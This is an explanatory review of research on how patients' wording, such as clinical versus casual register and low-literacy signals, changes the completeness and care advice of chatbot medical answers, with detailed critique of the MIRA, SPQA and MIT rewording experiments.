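# How the wording of patients' questions changes chatbots' medical answers: register and health literacy

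## Register, health literacy and what can change in an answer

People word their medical questions to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini very differently. One person might ask about the contraindications of ibuprofen, while another asks who shouldn't take it. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that composes a reply from the text it receives, so different wording can change the answer even when both people need the same information. If plainer wording leads to worse answers, people who know less about health will get less help.

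Register is the variety of language used in a particular situation. The relevant contrast here is between formal clinical wording and everyday, or colloquial, wording. For example, a cardiologist writes "myocardial infarction" in a patient's chart but says "heart attack" to her brother. Health literacy, which is easily confused with register, is a property of the person. *Health Literacy in Healthy People 2030*, from the US Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP), defines it as the degree to which people can find, understand and use information and services to make decisions about health. It also defines organizational health literacy as the degree to which an organization equitably enables people to do those things. Under that definition, whoever supplies the information is partly responsible for whether people can find, understand and use it.

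A model receives text and cannot observe a person's health literacy. It can pick up health-literacy signals, which are features of the written question, such as a missing or wrong medical term, that suggest high or low health literacy. The suggestion may be wrong.

A question's register and the health literacy it signals can vary independently. A doctor typing on her phone might write, "dad's on warfarin, INR 3.8, ok to skip tonight??" The wording is casual, but it shows clinical knowledge (the INR measures how slowly blood clots). Someone else might write, "I should be most grateful to learn whether the sugar illness passes to one's children." This is formal, but it suggests someone who doesn't know the word "diabetes". Researchers do not always separate the two. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions in English and Chinese, varies them separately, while *This Treatment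 Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats plain language as a stand-in for low health literacy.

A patient's wording is also a poor guide to that patient's health literacy. In *Using natural language processing and machine learning to classify health literacy*, Balyan, Crossley and colleagues (2019) collected 283,216 messages that 6,941 diabetes patients had sent to their doctors in a large Californian health system. They trained classifiers on 185 language features to predict how the patients had rated their own health literacy in a survey. Messages from patients with predicted low literacy had fewer words, more repetition and more concrete vocabulary. But the best classifiers put only 61 to 64 percent of patients in the right group. In one version of the test, 53 percent of patients had reported some limitation, so a program that always answered "limited" would have been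 right 53 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the classifier. The classifiers also had about forty messages per patient, while a chatbot may have one sentence.

### One question in four wordings

Xu and colleagues include a question about how the 9-valent HPV vaccine works and at what ages people can have it. The vaccine protects against nine types of human papillomavirus. The English versions of the question differ as follows.

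| Health-literacy signal | Register | Name for the vaccine | Wording about age | Wording about protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Formal | 9-valent human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine | "age restrictions for administration" | "mechanism of immune protection" |
| High | Colloquial | 9-valent HPV vaccine | "age restrictions" | "how does it protect the immune system" |
| Low | Formal | 9-valent HPV vaccine | "age limits for receiving" | "how does it help protect the body's natural defenses against infection" |
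| Low | Colloquial | 9-type HPV shot | "What ages can people get" | "how does it help protect the body" |

The grammar hardly varies. Every version is a concise, complete and correctly spelled question in two parts. The formal high-signal version relies on nouns ("administration", "mechanism"), while the others use a verb in the second half. The terms vary more. Both low-signal versions omit "immune", but only the last version replaces "valent" and "vaccine", using "9-type" and "shot" instead. These versions are mild imitations of a person who knows little about health.

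The versions also ask for different details, which is a real difficulty. A vaccine protects people through the immune system, but the colloquial high-signal version asks how it protects the immune system itself, which is a different and slightly confused question. The formal low-signal version makes much the same mistake. "Mechanism" also invites more immunology than "how does it help protect the body", which a model could fairly answer by explaining that the vaccine trains the body to recognize the virus before encountering it. So if the "mechanism" version gets an answer with more about antibodies, part of the difference may arise because the model correctly read a different request.

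A fair experiment changes the wording of a question but holds fixed the information need, which is what the person needs to learn. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.4, a 2026 OpenAI model, write the versions without altering the medical content, and two medically trained co-authors approved every one. This kept the information need roughly constant. Another of their questions is about scoring the GAD-7, a standard anxiety questionnaire. The colloquial low-signal version leaves out the questionnaire's name and mentions only a 7-question checklist for worry, so the model must work out which checklist that is before it can explain the scoring. There may be no clean way to avoid this, because people without the vocabulary do ask vaguer questions, and an experiment that removes all the vagueness becomes fairer but less realistic.

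### What can change in the answer

An answer can be factually correct and still be much less useful than another. One example, also from Xu and colleagues' set, is folic acid before pregnancy. Their checklist for a complete answer includes the standard dose of 0.4 mg a day, a start at least three months before conception, and a higher dose of 4 to 5 mg for women at high risk. It also includes the reason for the timing, which is that the neural tube (the future brain and spinal cord) closes in the third and fourth weeks of the embryo's life. A reply that only recommends folic acid to anyone planning a pregnancy is correct, but it leaves out how much to take and when to start. This is information loss, the omission of thresholds, timelines, mechanisms, risks or next steps from an otherwise correct answer.

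Advice on seeking care can change as well. Xu and colleagues give "see a doctor" on its own one of their two worst scores for usefulness, and give the best score to advice that names a trigger, such as a fever above 38.5°C or symptoms that last more than 48 hours. Care is reduced when a change of wording pushes the advice towards managing at home, not being seen, or having fewer tests. This change can harm patients most directly, though less care may be right for someone with a trivial complaint.

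Disclaimers can be hard to judge. Xu and colleagues propose a sensible test, which is to delete every "consult your doctor" and see whether the rest of the answer still helps a person judge the situation. The disclaimers were clutter if it does, but if it doesn't, the model avoided the question. Reading level and tone can also change, making a reply simpler, warmer or more condescending while its medical facts stay the same.

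The medical substance of an answer should stay the same however a person writes, but the wording should suit the reader. These two demands are in tension. Xu and colleagues combine them in an instruction they wrote for models, which is that a user's way of writing should affect only the "language form" of the reply, not its "substantive quality".

It is hard to simplify an answer without losing substance. A dose is easy to state plainly, since "0.4 mg a day" is short in any register. A mechanism is harder. The writer has to explain it in several plain sentences, use terms the reader may not know, or leave it out, and leaving it out is the quickest way to make a text easy. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* (Krenn, Loder and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies in which language models simplified leaflets and similar material. The models made the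 texts easier by the standard readability formulas, but often made them less accurate. A reply can also fail by keeping every fact in clinical language, which makes it useless to someone who cannot read it.

Not every omission is a fault. Xu and colleagues count a missing explanation of how a vaccine works as a loss, but they do not establish how much information an answer can omit before a patient can no longer decide well. It is reasonable to doubt that everyone who asks about a "shot" wants immunology, but much harder to argue that they don't need to know the ages at which it is given.

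### The gap between lay and professional vocabulary

Concern about patients' wording predates chatbots. *Evaluation of Controlled Vocabulary Resources for Development of a Consumer Entry Vocabulary* proposed a word list linking the terms patients know to those professionals use to index and describe health information. Researchers later built the Consumer Health Vocabulary, which pairs "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction" and "low blood sugar level" with "hypoglycemia". It contains 152,338 terms, according to *Ranking Medical Terms to Support Expansion of Lay Language Resources*.

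Patients' questions also contain more misspelled medical terms and longer background stories than professionals' questions, according to earlier work summarized in *Consumers’ Use of UMLS Concepts on Social Media*. Some misspellings, such as "byopsi" and "methastasis" in *Automatically Detecting Failures in Natural Language Processing Tools for Online Community Text*, look like attempts to write down a word the person has only heard. Sometimes patients and professionals use the same word to mean different things. *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases* points out that "negative" usually signals something bad, but a negative test result is often good news.

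Plovnick and Zeng (2004), in *Reformulation of Consumer Health Queries with Professional Terminology*, took 16 searches by patients and visitors at a Boston hospital, replaced lay terms and abbreviations with the preferred medical terms, and ran both versions on Google and on MedlinePlus, the US National Library of Medicine's site for the public. The medical terms improved the results for 42 percent of the searches, worsened them for 19 percent and made no difference to the rest. The best example is a parent's search for "flat head". Only 2 of the first 30 results were about babies, and the others included pages about screwdrivers and one about a guitar. Searching for the clinical name, "plagiocephaly", returned 25 relevant results out of 30. But replacing "petit mal seizure" with the official "epilepsy, absence" worsened the results on both sites, because a professional term helps only where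 the pages themselves use it.

McCray and Tse (2003), in *Search Failures in Consumer Health Information Systems*, found much less sign of a vocabulary problem. They examined 1,000 searches that had returned nothing on MedlinePlus and another 1,000 on ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry of medical trials. On each site, only 36 of the failed searches contained what McCray and Tse considered possible consumer terms. Misspellings were far more common, with 163 on MedlinePlus and 268 on ClinicalTrials.gov. More than a quarter of the searches on each site were relevant and free of errors but matched nothing the site held.

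These results conflict less than they seem to. McCray and Tse looked only at searches that returned no results. The Google search for "flat head" returned plenty of results, but they were about the wrong things, so their sample would have excluded a search like it. Lay vocabulary may do most of its harm when people get a wrong answer rather than no answer.

A language model has learned from both lay and medical text, so it does not need the user's words to match a document's words. This should remove much of the old problem of mismatched vocabulary, but the problem can return during retrieval, when a system looks up documents or standard medical terms before answering. For example, if a parent asks about a baby's "flat head" and the system retrieves pages about flat-head screws, the model bases its answer on the wrong material.

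### How the experiments measure a difference

Most studies of wording use paired rewording, in which the researcher puts the same question to a model in two or more wordings and compares the answers. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so even identical questions can get different answers. This run-to-run variation is the baseline for measuring any effect of wording.

Yun and colleagues show why studies of wording need to measure how often answers differ when the question stays the same. They gave eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials together with a question in a positive or a negative form (does the treatment work, or does it not work?). Answers to the two forms agreed about the direction of the evidence in 72.0 percent of pairs. When the researchers asked the same positive question twice, the answers agreed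 in 76.2 percent of pairs. The wording therefore accounts for about four of the 28 percentage points of disagreement, and ordinary inconsistency accounts for the rest. Studies that compare average scores are less likely to mistake this inconsistency for an effect of wording than studies that count mismatched pairs, because random variation raises some scores and lowers others, while an effect of wording moves the average in one direction.

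Thousands of answers are too many for doctors to read, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that scores other models' answers against a written rubric. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to score answers from 1 to 5 and left factual accuracy to two medically trained people. On a sample of 230 answers, the judge's scores for information loss, completeness and usefulness matched human scores exactly 73 to 83 percent of the time and almost never differed by more than a point. Because the judge came from the same family as GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, Xu and colleagues also checked for bias towards that model and found none, though only 27 of the answers came from it. Yun and colleagues avoided this issue by using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, which has a different architecture from the eight models they tested.

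A judge's errors only add noise if they affect both wordings equally. Mistaking plain language for thin content is more dangerous, because it would create the effect the experiment is designed to detect. Under Xu and colleagues' rubric, the judge therefore may not mark an answer down for simple language alone.

For reading level the usual tool is a formula. The reading grade level estimates, from the length of sentences and words, how many years of US schooling a text demands. The Flesch-Kincaid version is:

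grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The sentence "The vaccine helps your body make antibodies against nine types of the virus" has 13 words and 20 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 13 + 11.8 × (20 ÷ 13) − 15.59, or about 7.6. That is above the sixth-grade level that the American Medical Association recommends for patient materials. Shortening it to "The shot helps your body fight nine types of the virus" lowers the grade to 2.6 but drops the mention of antibodies. Changing "nine" to "ten" makes the sentence false without changing its grade. Krenn and colleagues call such formulas structural proxies. They found that in all 31 studies only experts, not lay readers, had judged whether the simplified texts were understandable.

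Studies of wording reach conflicting results, and much of the conflict comes from differences in what the wording can change in each study design. When a researcher writes out every symptom and test result, a casual style leaves the model with the same facts and appears to have no effect. When a general question is reworded, the wording is nearly all the information the model has about the person, and the effects are small. When a system has to get the facts from a patient, wording can determine which facts it receives, and in one such system the effect was large. An average over these designs would describe none of them, so it makes more sense to consider each design separately. The models' names and dates also matter, because a result for a 2024 model may not hold for one released in late 2026.

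## Experiments that reword general health questions

A general health question, such as how much folic acid to take before pregnancy, isn't about a particular patient, and a chatbot can answer it without information about symptoms or test results. So if a researcher rewords the question and the answer changes, the cause is either the wording or chance.

Two large experiments reworded general health questions, and their results seem to conflict. In May 2026, Xu and colleagues reported that models gave slightly less detailed answers to questions that suggested low health literacy. Rahman and Lybarger (2025), in *Evaluating Health Question Answering Under Readability-Controlled Style Perturbations*, found that almost any rewording made the answers worse, and that formal and expert wording worsened them most.

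### MIRA: 60 questions in eight wordings

The Medical Information Response Audit (MIRA) has 60 low-risk questions that come from clinical guidelines. They cover nine areas of medicine, including pregnancy, mental health, cancer screening and skin allergies, and none involves self-harm, psychosis or an emergency. Each question has eight versions, one for every combination of language (English or Chinese), register (formal or colloquial) and health-literacy signal (high or low).

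Xu and colleagues then added fixed phrases to the questions. Each prompt began with a polite greeting, a remark about having read something online, or neither. It also included a reference to an authority (for example, "According to ADA guidelines", meaning the American Diabetes Association), an acknowledgement that the chatbot is not a doctor, or neither. This made 60 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 4,320 prompts. The researchers put each prompt once to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B, which dates from 2024 and is older than the other four.

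The models almost never evaded a question or buried the answer in disclaimers, but their answers varied in information loss, which the model judge scored from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). An answer that scores 1 leaves out nothing important. In the rubric's example, it gives a blood sugar threshold in mg/dL, says that the reading must occur on two occasions, and explains the next step. An answer that scores 2 may soften one or two details, such as by giving an approximate range, as long as the person can still understand the issue and act on it. An answer scores 3 when a vague phrase replaces a threshold, timeline, mechanism or next step, and the person can no longer judge the situation alone. In the rubric's example, the answer tells the person that blood sugar varies and that high levels "could be concerning". An answer that scores 4 is mostly reassurance and referral, and one that scores 5 has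 no medical content.

Xu and colleagues call the boundary between 2 and 3 the most important one. Four of the five models averaged between 2.1 and 2.4, so the result depends largely on which side of that boundary the judge put each answer.

To separate the influences on the score, they fitted a regression, which estimates how much each feature of a prompt moves the score while the other features stay the same. They let each of the 60 questions have its own baseline, because some are harder to answer fully than others. Leaving out the terms for model, topic, framing and combinations of features, the result was:

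information loss = 2.360 + 0.117 × (low literacy signal) − 0.003 × (colloquial register) − 0.145 × (Chinese)

Each bracket is 1 if the prompt has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A low literacy signal therefore raised information loss by 0.117, while colloquial register made almost no difference. The low signal also worsened the scores for completeness (by 0.099) and usefulness (by 0.078). Colloquial wording made answers slightly more useful in English (by 0.039) but not in Chinese. The 0.117 applies to formal questions in English, and the average over both languages and both registers is 0.119.

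All five models left more out when the question suggested low health literacy:

| Model | Average information loss | Increase with a low literacy signal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.159 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.245 | 0.090 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.295 | 0.158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.323 | 0.150 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.947 | 0.100 |

Every model except Llama gave fuller answers to questions in Chinese than to questions in English. Xu and colleagues also tried an instruction meant to prevent the losses, with mixed results.

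### What a difference of 0.117 amounts to

The 0.117-point drop is an average. The judge gives only whole-number scores, so the drop is equivalent to a net loss of one point in about 12 of every 100 answers.

The low-signal wording lowered GPT-5.4's scores in many pairs but raised them in others. The low-signal version scored exactly one point worse in 510 of 2,160 matched pairs and at least two points worse in another 53, for a total loss of at least 616 points. But the average difference of 0.158 implies a net loss of only about 341 points, so the low-signal versions must have gained at least 275 points in other pairs. Xu and colleagues count the pairs that got worse but not those that got better. If each improvement was a single point, plainer wording made the answer worse about a quarter of the time and better about an eighth of the time.

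Some of this movement is probably run-to-run variation. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero, but that does not always remove the variation. They collected only one answer per prompt, so they could not measure any that remained. It is therefore unclear how many of the pairs that got worse did so because of the wording.

Two pairs of answers from GPT-5.4, both to questions in Chinese, illustrate what the points mean. One question was about caffeine during pregnancy. The answer to the high-signal version explained that a fetus clears caffeine slowly because it has little activity of an enzyme called CYP1A2. The answer to the low-signal version left the enzyme out, and its score went from 1 to 2, though the omission probably wouldn't affect a decision. The other question was about choosing foods with a low glycemic index, a measure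 of how quickly a food raises blood sugar. The answer to the low-signal version left out the cutoff (55 or less), which someone choosing between two kinds of rice would need. It also left out the reason the cutoff matters for blood sugar after meals, and the score went from 1 to 3.

Losses of two points or more are therefore the concerning ones, but they occurred in only 1.25 to 3.43 percent of pairs, depending on the model.

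Some answers left out information, but two medically trained co-authors found no factual errors in a sample of 230. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.3 percent, or some 280 of the 21,600 answers. Errors were therefore uncommon, but the sample is too small to compare the error rates of two wordings.

A person's choice of chatbot made more difference than their wording, though Llama 3.3 alone accounts for most of the gap between models. The best and worst models were 0.79 apart, nearly seven times the literacy effect. The four models other than Llama were within 0.16 of each other, which is not much more than the literacy effect. On these figures, someone who sounds uninformed and uses DeepSeek V4 Pro gets a fuller answer, on average, than someone who sounds well informed and uses Llama 3.3.

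In English, citing an authority raised information loss by 0.116 compared with the plain question, as much as a low literacy signal did, which makes the literacy effect harder to interpret. (In Chinese, citing an authority lowered information loss slightly, by 0.027.) A person who begins with "According to ADA guidelines" hardly sounds uninformed, so a shift of this size can occur even when the wording doesn't suggest that the person knows little. The model may be narrowing its answer to what the guidelines cover.

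There is also some doubt about the judge's accuracy. On answers from the four models not made by OpenAI, its information-loss scores were about 0.17 of a point more lenient than the human scores, a gap larger than the effect under study. The judge may well have been equally lenient towards both kinds of wording, but Xu and colleagues report its errors only by model family, not by literacy signal.

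### The comparison with real posts

All of MIRA's questions are tidy, which real ones often aren't, so Xu and colleagues also collected 150 posts from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, and 150 from Reddit communities including r/AskDocs and r/ChronicIllness. They kept only low-risk posts on roughly similar topics, had the same five models answer them, and averaged the scores for each model in each language. They then compared the order of these ten averages with the order in the main experiment, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.71 for information loss and 0.87 for severe cases.

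Models that leave a lot out when answering tidy questions also tend to leave a lot out when answering real ones. This is a finding about models. The real posts are no evidence for the literacy effect, because the study did not compare posts that sound well informed with posts that don't. The check also rests on only ten averages, with each model supplying two, so Xu and colleagues seem right to call it preliminary.

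### Whether the reworded questions ask the same thing

The registers barely differ in English, so this experiment had little chance of detecting an effect of register, even though its null result looks precise. The standard error is 0.014, and the effect in this experiment probably lies between −0.03 and +0.02.

Xu and colleagues print all eight versions of three questions. In the high-signal English versions of the question about the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire, the formal wording has "domains" where the colloquial one has "dimensions", and the only other difference is a preposition. Another question is about the ten-day observation method for rabies, which means watching the animal that bit someone to see whether it falls ill. Its supposedly colloquial high-signal version still contains the phrase "post-exposure rabies prophylaxis", which few people would use in conversation. The main difference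 between the low-signal versions of that question is that one has "ten-day watch period" and the other "10-day watch-and-wait approach". Very different answers to these two versions would be surprising.

The Chinese versions are better evidence. The colloquial low-signal version of the rabies question describes getting bitten or scratched, having the injection, and then waiting ten days to see what happens, which is much closer to how people speak. In the regression, the effect of register in Chinese was only 0.01 to 0.02, which suggests that casual phrasing alone has little effect when the question is still complete and clear. This finding may not apply to the fragmentary messages people type on their phones.

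The literacy comparison has nearly the reverse problem, because some of its wordings ask for different things. The low-signal English versions of the anxiety question do not name the GAD-7, and the colloquial Chinese version also leaves out that the questionnaire has seven questions. It asks how people can tell whether they are always worried and tense, what this kind of self-check looks at, and how the scoring works. A model could reasonably describe a different anxiety questionnaire, but the rubric bases the score on the requirements of the original question, which asks about the GAD-7.

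A few such cases could produce the whole effect. If the low-signal versions of seven of the 60 questions asked for less than the high-signal versions, and the answers to those seven each lost one point, the average over all 60 questions would shift by 7 ÷ 60, or 0.117. All five models could still show the effect, because they all received the same wordings.

However, the effect is nearly the same size in both languages and both registers, between 0.11 and 0.13, so a few unlucky rewordings could not explain it. The same questions would have to lose some of their meaning each time they were reworded. That is possible, since a question that depends on a technical name is hard to put plainly in any language, but the consistency of the effect makes this explanation a little less likely.

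The statistics also somewhat understate the uncertainty. The regression gives each question its own baseline but assumes that a low literacy signal has the same effect on all of them. If the effect is concentrated in a few questions, the precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of questions, 60, rather than on the 21,600 observations. A new set of 60 questions could easily give a noticeably different figure.

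All research of this kind has trouble checking that a rewording keeps its meaning. A common automatic method turns each sentence into a list of numbers and measures how close the two lists are. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, point out that this method can rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as very similar. They cite earlier work in which 38 percent of automatic rewordings changed the meaning despite high similarity scores. Their method uses a model trained to judge whether one statement implies another, and accepts a rewording only if each version implies the other. A model judge then reviews the accepted rewordings, and a clinical expert audits them.

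This rule suits the exam questions Alkaeed and colleagues applied it to, but it would work badly for questions meant to suggest low health literacy. A question about a checklist for worry does not imply a question about the GAD-7, so the rule would reject it, along with much of what people without medical vocabulary write. It may be better to keep the vague versions and write a separate checklist for each one of what a good answer would contain, so that any remaining information loss could be attributed to the model. For a vague question, the checklist might include working out which questionnaire the person means.

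### SPQA: Reddit questions in eight styles

Rahman and Lybarger took 350 questions from MedRedQA, a collection of 51,000 medical questions from Reddit with answers from experts. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrite each question in eight styles. Four are school levels (elementary, middle, high and graduate school), two are informal and formal, and two imitate a layperson and a medical expert. They call the test SPQA, for Style Perturbed Question Answering.

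Ten open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 answered all the original and reworded questions, giving 3,150 answers per model. They were four Llama 3 models, three Qwen3 models, Phi-4, and two smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Some were very small by current standards. GPT-4o also judged the answers. It gave each answer one of three grades for correctness, completeness, coherence, and how well its style suited the question, which Rahman and Lybarger converted to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. For correctness, it treated the Reddit expert's answer as the truth.

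The first row shows Qwen3-32B's scores on the original posts, and the other rows show how much those scores changed with each rewording.

| Wording of the question | Correctness | Completeness | Coherence | Fit of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original post | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Elementary school | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| Middle school | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| High school | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
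| Graduate school | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 |
| Informal | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Formal | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Layperson | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Expert | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The other models follow much the same pattern. Across all ten, the score fell in 309 of 320 such comparisons and rose in one. Averaged over the ten models, expert wording lowered correctness by about 0.08 and lay wording by about 0.02. One grade is worth 0.5 on this scale, so it is as if about 15 answers in 100 dropped a grade with expert wording and about 5 in 100 with lay wording.

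The last column suggests that models adapt their style less than one might expect. Similarly, in *Physician Perspectives on ChatGPT-4o as a Patient Resource for Abdominal Cancer Surgeries*, rewording questions at a fifth-grade level lowered the answers' reading grade level only from 15.6 to 14.5.

### What the rewriting removed

The drop from the original to a rewording may be due to facts lost in the rewriting as well as to the change in style. Rahman and Lybarger introduce their method with an example in which a person writes 364 words about their mother, whose foot was "severed and re-attached" after a car accident and who now has a shortened leg, a tilted pelvis and worsening back pain. The elementary-school version is 96 words long and says that she "hurt her foot and leg", without mentioning that the foot was severed.

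The scoring makes this worse because it compares the model's advice with that of the expert on Reddit, who read all 364 words, while the model was given only 96. If their advice differs, the judge can mark the model's as less correct, even if it is good advice for the shorter question.

Graduate students in health informatics checked 120 of the rewordings, 15 in each style. They found that 86.7 percent kept the full meaning, 12.5 percent kept part of it and 0.8 percent lost it. Rahman and Lybarger generously count the partial cases as successes and report that over 99 percent preserved the meaning. But about 13 questions in 100 lost at least some of their meaning, which is close to the number of answers per 100 that would have to drop a grade to produce the largest average fall in correctness. The questions that lost meaning may not be the ones whose answers got worse, but the two groups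 are similar enough in size that lost facts could explain a large part of the result.

The experiment has no neutral rewording, in which GPT-4o rewrites the post without changing its style. Comparing that with the original would have measured the effect of rewriting alone. Without it, the better comparison is between the rewordings, since GPT-4o wrote all of them. On average over the ten models, correctness fell by 0.02 with informal wording and 0.05 with formal wording, and lay wording did better than expert wording by a larger margin. The paper's warning about users with low literacy therefore rests mostly on the weaker comparison, the one with the original posts.

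That conclusion depends on GPT-4o's scores, which did not agree very well with people's. Their correlation with the scores of three medical students was 0.36. The students' correlation with each other was only 0.47, so the disagreement is partly due to the task itself. The MIRA judge exactly matched the human information-loss score for 82 percent of answers, probably because it had a detailed checklist for each question. Random disagreement tends to hide differences between styles, so low agreement alone would not explain why almost every score fell.

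The coherence scores are a stronger reason for doubt. For all ten models, coherence fell by more, on average, than correctness or completeness did, although Rahman and Lybarger write that coherence stayed relatively stable and that the other two fell the most. The drop in coherence is odd, because asking a question formally doesn't make a language model's answer less grammatical or logical. The judge was probably penalizing something other than coherence, perhaps a mismatch between the style of the answer and that of the question. If so, the same mismatch may have affected the correctness scores.

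### Why formal wording hurt in only one of the studies

Part of the explanation is that the rewordings in SPQA are much stronger. For the formal style, GPT-4o was told to rewrite a chatty post with precise grammar and "elevated word choice appropriate for a professional report", while MIRA's formal and colloquial versions often differ by a word or two. The SPQA posts are also long personal stories, so a formal rewrite can omit many more facts than a formal version of a one-sentence question. Finally, most of the models in MIRA are newer and larger than those in SPQA.

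But this doesn't explain why sounding knowledgeable helped in one study and hurt in the other. Rahman and Lybarger suggest that models learn mostly from neutral, well-formed text and do worse with anything unusual. This could explain a drop at both extremes, but not the results for MIRA, where more technical questions got fuller answers.

The answer keys may be a better explanation. In MIRA, the checklist was written for an original question in clinical language, such as "Age restrictions and immune protection mechanism of the 9-valent HPV vaccine". The formal high-signal version repeats this almost word for word, and the low-signal versions move away from it. In SPQA, the answer key is an expert's reply to an ordinary Reddit post. The original post scores best, the informal and lay versions stay fairly close to it, and the expert version is the furthest away. In both experiments, the best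 scores go to the wording that the answer key was written for, so each may partly be measuring how far a question has moved from that wording.

Expert wording may also change what counts as a good answer. If a question about back pain sounds like a doctor wrote it, a model might reasonably discuss drug classes and referral criteria, whereas the Reddit expert told a worried person what to do next. The judge would find a difference between the two answers, but it wouldn't mean the model had failed.

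A researcher could test this explanation by writing half of the original questions in plain language and half in clinical language, drawing up a checklist for each, and then rewording each question in the other style. If the literacy effect is real, the plain versions should get less complete answers in both halves. If the checklists are responsible, the effect should reverse in the half that began in plain language.

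Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either study by early December 2026, and the closest experiments differ from them in essential ways. When Yun and colleagues gave the models the relevant trial summaries, plain and technical questions got about equally consistent answers. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) reports a similar null result with complete patient records. In a small test in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), the most formal questions scored worst, as in SPQA, but no strong effect of formality remained after the researchers removed nine runs that had failed for unrelated reasons.

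Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *CLINIC*, asked 13 models health questions in lay language as part of a much larger test in 15 languages. These lay-language questions are multiple choice, so they can show whether a model still understands plain wording but not whether its answers suffer the kind of loss that Xu and colleagues found. A model that only has to pick an option can't leave out a dose or a timeline.

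## Experiments that reword requests for advice on seeking care

When someone describes a rash and asks whether to worry, a chatbot may send them to a clinic or suggest waiting at home. Most of the evidence on whether wording changes this advice comes from one group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which published three experiments between June 2025 and September 2026. The group warned in its first paper that rewording leads models to recommend less care, but in its latest it warned mainly about unnecessary care.

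### Nine changes to a patient's message

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, took patients' messages from two collections. OncQA pairs a GPT-4-written summary of each cancer patient with a question from that patient, and r/AskaDocs contains health questions from Reddit. After removing cases in which the patient's sex matters medically, the researchers had 61 messages from OncQA and 147 from r/AskaDocs.

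The researchers changed each message in nine ways. Llama 3 8B, a small 2024 model from Meta, made four of the changes: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding dramatic language (labelled "colorful" in the paper). The other five used simple text rules to replace full stops with exclamation marks, put typos in 3 percent of the characters, insert stray spaces, make the text all lowercase and make it all capitals. In one OncQA message, a woman taking melanoma drugs asks whether a new rash is a side effect. The dramatic version opens with "Oh god", and the uncertain version adds "I think", "perhaps", "maybe" and "I'm not sure".

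Four models answered the messages: GPT-4 from 2023, two Llama 3 models from 2024 (8B and 70B), and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine. Their prompt was to act as a physician and to recommend treatment if the message contained enough information. Each model answered each version three times, at a temperature of 0.7. Llama 3 8B then labeled each answer yes or no on three questions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether the patient should come in to a clinic, urgent care or an emergency department, and whether the patient should have a test, a referral or some other medical resource.

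### How often the advice changed

The researchers counted three outcomes for each question. A changed recommendation is any switch between yes and no when the wording changes. Reduced care is a switch towards less care, and the third outcome is reduced care for a patient who clinicians had judged needed more. The researchers could check for these errors only in the 80 percent of OncQA messages and 60 percent of r/AskaDocs messages that had clinicians' answers.

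Because the advice can change even when the wording doesn't, the researchers reran the original messages and subtracted the rate at which the advice switched from every figure. For example, if the advice switched for 10 messages in 100 when the originals were rerun and for 23 with the dramatic versions, the reported figure would be 13. This corrects the averages but doesn't show which individual switches the wording caused.

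The table gives these differences in percentage points, averaged over the four models and both collections.

| Change to the message | Managing at home: changed | Managing at home: reduced care | Managing at home: wrongly reduced care | Coming in: reduced care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
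| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Stray spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

Dramatic language had the largest effect on advice about managing at home, but the ranking is uncertain. The margins of error are 4.7 points for dramatic language and 3.2 for typos, so the two ranges overlap. When the researchers set the temperature to zero, swapping the patient's gender changed the advice most often instead, in 32.5 percent of cases, compared with 25.5 percent for dramatic language and 24.2 percent for capitals. The paper's table for this test lists 24.0 percent for the unchanged messages, although the researchers assume a baseline of zero in the text. If 24.0 percent is the right baseline, dramatic language added only 1.5 points.

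### More care as well as less

The changed-recommendation and reduced-care rates both appear to be shares of all messages, so subtracting the second from the first gives the share of advice that moved towards more care. For advice on managing at home, the result for dramatic language is 12.9 − 6.5 = 6.4 points, so it pushed about as many patients towards care as away from it. With typos, 6.0 of the 7.0 points were towards more care, while with lowercase text nearly all the movement was towards less. Dramatic language also changed advice about tests and referrals by 6.9 points, of which only 1.1 were reductions.

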